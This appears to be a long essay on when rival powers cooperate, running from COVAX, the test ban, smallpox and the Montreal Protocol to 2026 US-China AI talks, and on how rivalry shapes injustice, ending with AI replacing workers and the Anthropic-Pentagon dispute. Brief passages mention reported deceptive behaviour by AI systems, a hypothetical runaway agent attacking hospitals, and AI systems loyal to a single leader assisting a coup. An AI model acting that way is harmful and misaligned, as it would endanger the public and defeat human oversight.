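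Governments, charities and international agencies set up COVAX in 2020 to buy vaccines jointly and share them according to population. They aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach 1 billion until January 2022. Rich countries helped pay for COVAX, but they also bought vaccines directly from manufacturers. Health researchers Anthony So and Joshua Woo found that governments had reserved 7.48 billion doses by mid-November 2020, just over half of them for high-income countries, which have 14% of the world's people.

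By April 2021 health workers had given about 700 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine. The World Health Organization reported that 87% had gone to high-income and upper-middle-income countries and 0.2% to low-income countries, which have about 9% of the world's people. By the end of the year, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Sam Moore and colleagues at the University of Warwick later estimated that sharing vaccines according to need would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021.

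Nobody had to cheat to produce this result. Anyone could follow each country's doses day by day on public websites, but no government had promised to wait its turn. Rich countries stood to gain from vaccinating the rest of the world, through more trade and perhaps fewer new variants, but their voters had more to gain from being vaccinated first.

Technological competition was only a small part of the failure, because countries also withheld vaccine doses from friendly nations. In March 2021 Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia, and India halted most exports as its own cases rose. Rivalry between the United States and China both hurt and helped. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had run a secret social media campaign to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines while the pandemic was killing people there. But China and Russia, and later the United States,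 also sent doses abroad partly to win friends.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini that was far more powerful than its designers expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the 23-man crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. As testing continued, scientists found radioactive strontium in children's teeth thousands of miles from any test site. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 without a formal agreement, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a series it had prepared in secret, and the United States followed.

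In 1963 the American, British and Soviet governments wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on how to check for violations. Geologists could easily mistake a small underground explosion for an earthquake, so the Americans asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviets, who regarded inspectors as spies, offered two or three. The negotiators then left out underground tests, and in July they took about ten days to draft a treaty that banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Aircraft could detect a test in the air by collecting its debris far outside the country responsible, which was how the Americans had discovered the first Soviet bomb in 1949.

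The three governments kept to the treaty. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and had fallen to about 0.005 by 2000. The peak was only about 5% of the dose from natural sources, though people near the test sites had received far more. France and China never signed. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

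The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which had spread radioactive fallout, but it did little to slow the arms race. That helps to explain why both sides accepted it. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that underground testing continue vigorously, and each country carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963.

### Smallpox

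In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union gave about 1.4 billion doses of vaccine over the next two decades. An American, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign that began in 1967, when the disease was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about 2 million. The last person to catch it naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia in October 1977.

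The campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $300 million, and the countries that still had the disease paid roughly two-thirds. The United States had no smallpox, but it was spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and border checks to keep it out, so eradication would soon pay for itself. Field workers could easily see whether a country was succeeding, because nearly everyone with smallpox has an obvious rash and survivors usually have scars. Governments had little reason to cheat, since hiding cases would mostly harm their own people.

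The superpowers cooperated against smallpox despite their rivalry, even through the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War. The rivalry may have helped, because both wanted credit in Africa and Asia. In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, both governments also promised never to make weapons from germs, but the treaty provided for no inspections. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who defected in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had kept a stockpile of 20 tonnes of smallpox virus, which became more useful as a weapon once other countries stopped vaccinating. By his account, the Soviet Union was secretly producing the virus during the same years that it was helping to eradicate the disease.

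### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They soon agreed to a complete phase-out, with extra time for poorer countries and a fund to help them pay for it. The protocol also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so countries had little to gain by refusing to join.

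The United States would have gained from cutting its CFCs whatever other countries did. The Environmental Protection Agency put the cost to the country at about $21 billion over the following century. It valued the benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined. Estimates over such a long period are rough, but even the estimated benefit of acting alone was more than 60 times the cost. In terms of the payoff tables, cutting CFCs was the country's best choice whether or not others did the same, so it was in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a trust game.

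Competition between companies eventually helped. The largest producer, the American firm Du Pont, opposed regulation for years. When it began to expect American rules, it preferred an international agreement that would bind its European competitors too. It was also well placed to sell substitutes, and European producers suspected that it had planned this all along.

Countries have since phased out almost 99% of the substances that the protocol controls. In 2022 its scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The one serious case of cheating involved a banned gas, CFC-11. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of it had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had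 been using the gas to make insulating foam. The cheating had gone on for years, but the factories could not prevent people in other countries from measuring the air. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again within about two years.

### The conditions they had in common

The successes suggest that rivals cooperate when the danger harms each of them directly, others can easily detect cheating, only a few parties have to agree, and a substitute makes compliance cheap.

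| Case | Harm to each party | Cheating easy to detect | Few parties needed | Compliance cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes, but later | No | Yes | No |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Less, once vaccinated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallpox eradication | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, but uncertain | No | Yes | Yes |
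| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, eventually |

Cooperation evidently does not need all four. Smallpox had to disappear from more than 30 countries, including some at war, and a single country that gave up could have reinfected the others. Success is usually unlikely when so many countries must do their part. If each has a 95% chance of doing so, 3 countries will all succeed about 86% of the time, but 30 countries only about 21%. The WHO could raise each country's chances by sending vaccine and staff to those that were struggling. Nobody could have used such help to get a government to give up bombs it wanted to keep.

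Easy compliance seems to matter most, and technology is only one way to achieve it. Negotiators can also leave out the hardest commitments. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but let countries test underground and keep their weapons. The danger is that a treaty may be easy to sign because it leaves most of the problem unaddressed.

These are only six cases, and the conditions come from them, so it isn't surprising that the conditions fit. Climate change is a fairer test.

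### Testing the conditions on climate change

Climate change meets some of the conditions fairly well. Countries can estimate each other's carbon dioxide emissions from fuel use and, increasingly, from satellite data. China, the United States, India, the European Union and Russia produce about three-fifths of the world's greenhouse gases, so an agreement among these five would cover most emissions.

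Most of the harm from each country's emissions falls on other countries. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide, close to the Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate, and that 15% of this damage falls on the country that emitted it. That country avoids $30 of damage to itself by not emitting the tonne.

- If the cut costs less than **$30**, the country gains by making it alone.
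- If it costs **$30 to $200**, the world gains but the country loses, unless others make cuts in return.
- If it costs more than **$200**, it is not worth making.

CFCs were in the top group for the United States, but in the 1990s most large cuts in carbon dioxide were in the middle group, so we would expect failure, and that is what happened. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would bind the United States but not developing countries or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, set binding targets only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. Senators of both parties feared losing industry to China.

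As solar panels and batteries became cheaper, many cuts moved from the middle group to the top one. Despite their countries' growing rivalry, President Obama and Xi Jinping announced their national climate plans together in November 2014, which helped bring about the Paris Agreement a year later. The UN Environment Programme's projection of warming by 2100 has fallen from 3–3.5°C at the time of Paris to 2.8°C under the policies in force in 2025. Yet global emissions were still rising in 2024, and the United States left the agreement for a second time in January 2026. The conditions explain the timing of progress quite well, but they do little to explain why the American position changes with the presidency when the costs and damages stay about the same.

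### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries would suffer if either one's software launched missiles by mistake, and keeping the promise required almost no sacrifice, since neither government wanted to hand the decision to a machine. Outsiders can't check whether either country is keeping it, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. That matters less when neither side wants to break the promise, but for the same reason the promise does less to change what they do.

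By September 2026, the United States was accusing China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American AI systems, while China accused the United States of wanting a monopoly, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In an essay on pacing that month, Amodei called for cooperation with China and continued restrictions on selling it advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by criticizing "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his remarks a Cold War playbook. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought that a formal agreement might be close to impossible, but that it would be enough for Trump and Xi to acknowledge that AI posed risks to both countries.

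When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments went slightly further. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

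Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, pointed out that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement and do not limit either country's AI. She classed them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so less likely to enter a conflict by accident. During the Cold War, for example, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea forbade, among other things, mock attacks on the other side's ships.

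A naval captain knows when another ship has aimed its guns at him, but a government may not know about an AI incident in a rival country. Such an incident could be a laboratory accident, the theft of a model or a cyberattack by an agent that nobody had told to attack. A government that reports one reveals what its systems can do and how they fail, so it has the most reason to keep quiet about the incidents its rival most needs to know about. A channel for reporting incidents might still be useful when an incident has already crossed the border. If a runaway American AI agent were attacking Chinese hospitals, Washington would want Beijing to know that it had not ordered the attack.

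Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, hoped the dialogue would go further, and said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi met anyway in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

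That would cover far more than the 2024 statement, but it is vaguer, since an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds counts as "involved". The Chinese account is vaguer still. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a state news agency report republished by Guangming Online, says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions no agreement on military operations.

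On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They did not announce talks on reducing nuclear weapons, which Trump has sought since his first term. China refuses to join such talks because, it says, its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan, since a country that is behind is reluctant to stop developing its weapons.

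### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United Nations has tried to give governments a common account of the facts about AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it voted 117–2 to appoint the panel's 40 members. China, Russia and America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Newsday reported that an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Rivalry with China does not explain the American vote very well, because countries that share American worries about China voted in favour. The Trump administration has also objected to UN bodies unrelated to technology.

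The AI panel resembles the scientific bodies that advise governments on climate change and ozone, but it works faster and is more independent of governments. It reports every year, while each round of the climate panel's reports takes six or seven years and governments approve the summaries line by line. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to have more say over the AI panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Companies may threaten the panel's independence more than governments do, since four of its 40 experts work mainly for large American technology firms.

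In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel said that governments need evidence to act on, but that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late. The ozone negotiators had less of this problem, because in 1985 scientists could show ministers a map of the ozone hole. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, could cite growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems but could not say how much danger it indicated. He said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

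The first dialogue took place in Geneva that month. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the chairs' summary recorded that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The next dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs must first seek "common understandings" on priorities. This is slow for a technology whose developers release new models every few months. But the 1985 treaty that preceded the Montreal Protocol set no limits on CFCs. It committed governments to research and further talks, and they agreed on limits two years later.

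### The joint statement on cryptography

Rival companies can cooperate more quickly than rival states. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, promptly told the US government, and consulted it about what to disclose. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies are withholding their methods and will move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

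Most of the conditions favoured cooperation. Both companies depend on this cryptography, so an attack on it would hurt them too. Only two companies and a government had to agree. A substitute already existed, although replacing the cryptography in millions of old devices will be slow and expensive. Either company could have published first and taken the credit, but doing so would have helped criminals attack its own customers.

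Since two competitors had found weaknesses within months of each other, neither could assume that silence would keep the weaknesses secret. The companies' statement urged everyone to switch quickly, partly because "American labs are not the only research labs." But the cooperation was national. The US government was the only one the companies mentioned telling. A government that learns of such a weakness early can protect its own networks, and it can also read other people's messages until they switch too.

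The public warning reduces that advantage because banks in both Shanghai and New York can read it, and the new standards are open to everyone. The companies promised safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but the details are secret, so outsiders cannot yet judge the safeguards or the size of the danger. This secrecy is sensible, but it makes verification harder, as it does in weapons laboratories.

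### Can rivalry and cooperation be kept apart?

One view is that rivals can compete on some matters and cooperate on others. Bessent expressed this view after the Shenzhen meeting, when he said that keeping humans involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested that the two countries might build trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Cooperation against smallpox is the best evidence for this view, and the test ban also supports it. The Shenzhen meeting supports it modestly, since the leaders talked about AI despite new chip restrictions that week.

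Others hold that rivalry ruins cooperation even on matters where both sides would gain. Test-ban talks were making progress in the spring of 1960 when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The Paris summit meant to advance the talks collapsed, and the two countries did not sign a test-ban treaty until 1963. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until November.

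Rivals seem able to separate cooperation from competition mostly when an agreement would not change who is ahead. Eradicating smallpox gave neither superpower an advantage. The test ban gave neither one much, because both could keep testing underground. The Baruch Plan would have restricted the competition itself, by ending the American nuclear monopoly and the Soviet attempt to break it. By this test, agreements on human control over nuclear weapons and on warnings about accidents are easy to separate from the AI race. Limits on the pace of AI development are not, because pace is what the United States and China are competing over. Such limits would be more like the Baruch Plan, but in 1946 only one side had the bomb, whereas Chinese AI systems are now close enough to American ones that a limit might not preserve a large gap.

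The 2022 climate talks do not fit this explanation, because pausing them did not put China ahead in anything. China could use the pause to punish the United States because Washington valued the talks. Even cooperation on a harmless subject can become leverage in this way, and the more one side cares about it, the more leverage the other has. Having a body that neither rival controls run the work gives some protection. The WHO's smallpox teams did not need good relations between the rivals to keep vaccinating, and the UN's AI panel began work even though the United States had voted against it. The incident channel lacks this protection because two governments run it and either can stop answering.

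## What rivalry does to injustice

Agreements between governments do little for people whose own government treats them unjustly. Those people usually need more power before anyone will offer them anything, as the campaigners in Birmingham found. A foreign rival can increase their power without meaning to, if their government needs their help or worries about how its treatment of them looks abroad. But the rivalry can also give the government an excuse to silence them.

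### Segregation as a problem for diplomats

In December 1952 the US Justice Department submitted a brief to the Supreme Court in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case in which the Court would rule against segregated public schools. Though not a party to the case, the department supported the Black families who had sued, and it based part of its argument on the Cold War. Its lawyers wrote that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and makes even friendly nations doubt America's devotion to democracy. They quoted nearly two pages from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who said the damage to foreign relations had grown over the previous six years. Some Soviet attacks were false, he added, but the "undeniable existence" of discrimination made them effective. The lawyers also cited a report that Washington businesses often refused food and lodging to dark-skinned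 foreign officials until they learned the officials were not American.

*Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (Dudziak, 1988) uses State Department records to argue that Cold War concerns about America's image abroad were an important reason for the government's support of civil rights. Newspapers around the world reported on American racism, Soviet publications exploited it, and American diplomats in Asia, Africa and Latin America found it harder to promote democracy. The government's foreign broadcaster was reporting the *Brown* ruling to Eastern Europe within an hour of the decision on 17 May 1954. The American consul in Dakar wrote that school segregation had lowered American prestige among Africans there more than any other single factor.

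One objection is that this credits diplomats with what Black Americans won for themselves. Lawyers for the NAACP, the leading civil rights organization, had spent some twenty years doing the legal work that led to *Brown*. President Truman also wanted Black votes, and he cited his administration's civil rights briefs when he campaigned in Harlem in 1948. Dudziak accepted most of this. She called foreign policy one critical factor among others and did not claim that it decided any judge's vote. The Court's opinion does not mention the Cold War.

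The legal scholar Derrick Bell went further than Dudziak, arguing that white Americans accommodate Black people's interest in equality only when it converges with their own, and that the Cold War had produced such a convergence. But in *Brown as an Anticommunist Decision* (2004), Bell wrote that he did not mean to belittle the NAACP's lawyers, and he agreed that civil rights progress after the war would have come even without *Brown*. Litigation and Cold War pressure are compatible explanations, because the lawsuits gave the Court something to decide and embarrassment abroad gave the Justice Department more reason to take sides.

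Dudziak observed in a later paper that *Brown* also helped the American image abroad whether or not desegregation followed. Little desegregation followed for a decade. In the 1963–64 school year, about 1% of Black pupils in the eleven states of the old Confederacy went to school with white children. The figure reached about a third by 1968, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allowed the government to withhold federal money from segregated districts. It took years of mass protest to get that law through Congress.

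Foreign opinion did sometimes help with enforcement. President Eisenhower repeatedly refused to endorse *Brown* in public. But in September 1957, when a mob and the governor of Arkansas kept nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, he sent in paratroopers and told the country that its enemies were "gloating over this incident".

### A welfare race

The historian Eric Hobsbawm similarly wrote that the West owed its social security and rising wages to fear, including fear of Soviet communism. Social spending in 18 rich democracies did rise from 10.6% of GDP in 1960 to 21.5% in 1990, but it might have risen anyway as populations aged and grew richer.

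Obinger and Schmitt (2011), in *Guns and Butter? Regime Competition and the Welfare State during the Cold War*, were the first to test the claim statistically. They studied 16 Western European and five Eastern Bloc countries from 1961 to 1989 and found that a country's social spending rose faster in the year after spending had risen in the rival bloc. When average spending in the rival bloc rose by one extra percentage point of GDP, a country's own spending rose by about 0.28 points the following year. The estimate controls for economic growth, employment, the share of old people and how much the country already spent.

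The evidence is weaker for the West alone. Obinger and Schmitt found no clear effect of Eastern spending on Western spending over the whole period. They found a large effect in the 1970s, but none they could distinguish from chance in the 1960s or 1980s. The oil crises also raised social spending in the 1970s, but adjusting for them did not change the overall result.

If Western governments feared revolution, as Hobsbawm's explanation holds, the effect should also have been larger where communist parties won many votes, and perhaps in countries close to the Iron Curtain. Obinger and Schmitt found neither pattern. However, their data begin in 1961, so they omit the years just after the war, when memories of mass unemployment were fresh and communism was most attractive to Western workers. In *The Cold War and the Welfare State in Western Europe*, Petersen, Mioni and Obinger argue that governments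 in those years did use social policy to secure mass loyalty against communism.

Eastern governments had more to fear, because their citizens could not vote them out and had sometimes rebelled. After unrest in Poland in the early 1970s, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev urged the Polish government to win support by modernizing its social policies. East Germany had lost about 3.6 million people, many of them young and skilled, to the West before 1961. It responded partly by improving benefits, but only after building the Berlin Wall.

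### Conscripting wealth

Wars on the scale of 1914 and 1939 required millions of ordinary people to fight, and people at home could ask what the rich were giving up. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that governments taxed the rich more heavily in response. If the state conscripts the poor, fairness seems to require that it also take more money from the rich. The top rate of income tax in the United States rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918, and in Britain it rose from about 8% to over 50%.

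High tax rates in two countries prove little, since every government at war needs money. Scheve and Stasavage therefore compared countries that raised mass armies in the First World War with countries that did not, and found that progressive taxation grew much more in the first group. They then examined inheritance taxes in 19 countries over two centuries. According to Good Authority, a political science site, they found in both studies that mass warfare did more than the spread of voting to bring about progressive taxes. The economist Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion about income tax in rich countries. In her abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), she attributes substantial increases in top rates to wars in which more than 2% of the population served.

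Dorr and Shin (2020) added a qualification in *War, inequality, and taxation*. They found that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where the elite lacks the economic resources to prevent it. The rich expect to lose property in a war, which gives them their own argument for lower taxes. Conscripts' families may have welcomed higher taxes on the rich, but these taxes were compensation for a harm that the war itself had done, and the families would surely have preferred to avoid that harm.

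### When giving way is the cheapest choice

A government competing with a rival needs loyalty, labour or allies, so it makes concessions to people who might withhold them. This explains desegregation, welfare benefits and wartime taxes.

The clearest example is from 1941, when American factories were arming Britain and many of them refused to hire Black workers. A. Philip Randolph, who led a union of railway porters, threatened to bring 100,000 marchers to Washington. President Roosevelt banned discrimination in the defence industries six days before the march was due, and Randolph called it off. Roosevelt also created a committee to investigate complaints, but Congress let it lapse in 1946, after the war ended.

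Suppose a group will not cooperate until the government meets its demands. The government can tolerate the refusal, give in or repress the group, and it chooses the option that does it the least harm. The numbers below are invented and include only the harm to the government.

| | Put up with it | Give way | Repress | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little rivalry | 20 | 30 | 40 | Put up with it |
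| Intense rivalry | 50 | 30 | 40 | Give way |
| Intense rivalry, and the public fears traitors | 50 | 30 | 20 | Repress |

In the second row, rivalry helps the group because its refusal to cooperate does more damage. Roosevelt was in roughly this position in 1941, and Congress was back in the first row by 1946. In the third row, the group's cooperation is just as valuable, but fear of the enemy has made it politically easy to punish people who refuse. More rivalry can therefore help or hurt the same group, depending on whether it adds more to the damage refusal does than to the ease of repression.

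### Dissent as disloyalty

The administration that supported the families in *Brown* was also investigating its own employees for disloyalty. In 1947 Truman ordered a loyalty check on everyone entering civilian jobs in the executive branch. In 1951 he lowered the standard of proof so that a "reasonable doubt" about someone's loyalty was enough, and officials reopened the cases of 565 employees they had already cleared, according to Dudziak. Private employers used the Attorney General's list of subversive organizations to screen their own workers. People now usually call this campaign McCarthyism, although it began before Senator Joseph McCarthy became famous for it.

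Civil rights campaigners were easy to accuse of communism. Paul Robeson, a Black singer and actor who admired the Soviet Union, told a congress in Paris in 1949 that American racism resembled Hitler's. Employers blacklisted him as a communist, though he apparently never joined the party, and the State Department took away his passport. The government was reducing its embarrassment abroad both by attacking segregation in court and by keeping a famous critic at home. The baseball player Jackie Robinson, who disagreed with Robeson, told a congressional committee that Black Americans had been angry long before there was a Communist Party.

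Unions lost even more. A 1947 law pressed union officers to swear that they were not communists, and in 1949 and 1950 the Congress of Industrial Organizations, one of the country's two union federations, expelled eleven unions that it considered communist-led. Local 22 in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, a branch of one of these unions, represented thousands of mostly Black tobacco workers. It had registered many Black voters and helped to elect a Black alderman in 1947. Some of its leaders were communists, and its opponents made that the main issue. In 1950 it narrowly lost its last election to represent the factory's workers. The Cold War was only part of the cause, because the company had also been replacing many of the Black workers with machines.

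Some historians think that the anticommunist campaign narrowed the civil rights movement. Legal equality suited American propaganda, but demands for higher wages or public housing sounded communist. It is hard to know how far a union-based movement would have got in the South without the Cold War, because employers there had been breaking strikes for decades.

Segregationists used the Cold War too. *Brown and Red* (Briker and Driver, 2022) showed that many Americans regarded segregation as a defence against communism. They said that integration was a communist idea, that Moscow wanted racial conflict, and that civil rights activists had communist ties. Briker and Driver argue that many who said this believed it. The Cold War gave both sides arguments, so a foreign rival cannot by itself explain why segregation lost.

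### The price in poorer countries

On 27 June 1954, six weeks after *Brown*, President Jacobo Árbenz of Guatemala resigned under pressure from a rebel force that the CIA had organized. His government had been giving uncultivated land to about 100,000 peasant families, and Washington feared that communists were gaining influence over him. The new regime took most of the land back. A civil war that began in 1960 killed or "disappeared" some 200,000 people. A truth commission found in 1999 that 83% of the victims it had identified were Maya and that the state and its allies had committed 93% of the abuses.

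Guatemala's landowners and army officers had their own reasons to oppose land reform, so the superpower rivalry did not create the injustice, but it gave their side weapons and training. The helpful mechanism failed because the United States needed a friendly government in Guatemala but not the support of the Maya. The superpowers also armed opposing sides in Vietnam, Angola and elsewhere, in wars that killed millions.

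Competition with communism sometimes helped poor people abroad. The United States supported land reform in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan after 1945, partly because it expected landless peasants to become communists. These reforms greatly reduced rural inequality.

In South Africa, the white government presented itself as an anticommunist ally, and some Western governments were slow to punish it for apartheid. The Soviet Union armed the government's opponents. President F. W. de Klerk legalized the African National Congress in February 1990, less than three months after the Berlin Wall fell, and later said that the collapse of Soviet communism had made the decision easier. Strikes, protests and sanctions had already made apartheid expensive, but the end of the Cold War rivalry seems to have helped end it.

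### When a state needs fewer people

Randolph's bargain depended on the government needing workers, and the case for taxing the rich in wartime depended on it needing soldiers. Military technology was already reducing the need for soldiers before modern AI. About 12 million Americans were in uniform in 1945, close to 9% of the population. The share was under 2% even at the height of the Vietnam War, and it is now about 0.4%. Canadians for Tax Fairness, summarizing a later book by Scheve and Stasavage, says that the wartime argument for taxing the rich no longer persuades people, as technology allows wars with fewer soldiers.

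AI could do the same to most kinds of work. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people, and that competition will push states and companies to replace people wherever machines are cheaper. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compared a country run on AI to one that depends on oil revenue. A ruler whose money comes from oil has less reason to educate citizens or listen to them.

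Replacing soldiers and officials would also remove a check on people who try to seize power. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered an attack on the Russian parliament, and their coup collapsed when officers refused to carry it out. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that machines loyal to one leader might not refuse. They proposed that developers train AI systems not to assist a coup, and that no small group have sole access to the most capable systems.

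In the table's terms, AI could cut the loss from putting up with a refusal from 50 to 10, because machines would do the work that people withheld. Giving way at a loss of 30 would then make no sense, however intense the rivalry. AI could also make repression cheaper, since software can read millions of messages that a secret police force would otherwise have to employ a large staff of clerks to read.

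But AI could also make concessions cheaper. If it made a country several times richer, a generous pension for everyone might cost the government 5 instead of 30, which is less than it would lose from even a weak group's refusal. This applies more to money than to power, because a rich country's leaders may still lose as much as ever by letting citizens remove them from office.

The strongest evidence against this pessimism is that democracies already look after many people they do not need. Retired people rarely fight or work, yet pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets, largely because pensioners vote and a vote counts the same whether or not the voter is useful. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the money for its citizens. Voting protects people only while elections are fair and officials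 obey the results. Officials have done so until now partly because a government could not function if enough people refused to obey it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

If machines replace people who might have refused an order, the company that makes the machines may be the only one left that can refuse. Anthropic tried to refuse in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The company's terms let them use it for offensive cyber operations, among other things, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

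In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the company's restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it.

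Anthropic argued that Congress had not written the existing surveillance laws with AI in mind, so a lawful use of AI could still be dangerous. It also said that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it change suppliers.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a company that forbids certain uses has a veto over them. One official said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission in real time whenever it wanted an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon, arguing that a military cannot plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. The Pentagon has also said that it does not intend to use Claude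 for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions would have constrained it little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who decides how the military uses Claude.

Two courts have reached opposite results. Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation separately. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had given the company no proper chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge also found the label hard to reconcile with an email that a senior official sent Amodei the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, which said "we are very close here".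 She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. When the same court refused in April to suspend the designation, it gave weight to the country being in "an active military conflict". The Cold War courts that upheld loyalty oaths were similarly reluctant to overrule the government on security.

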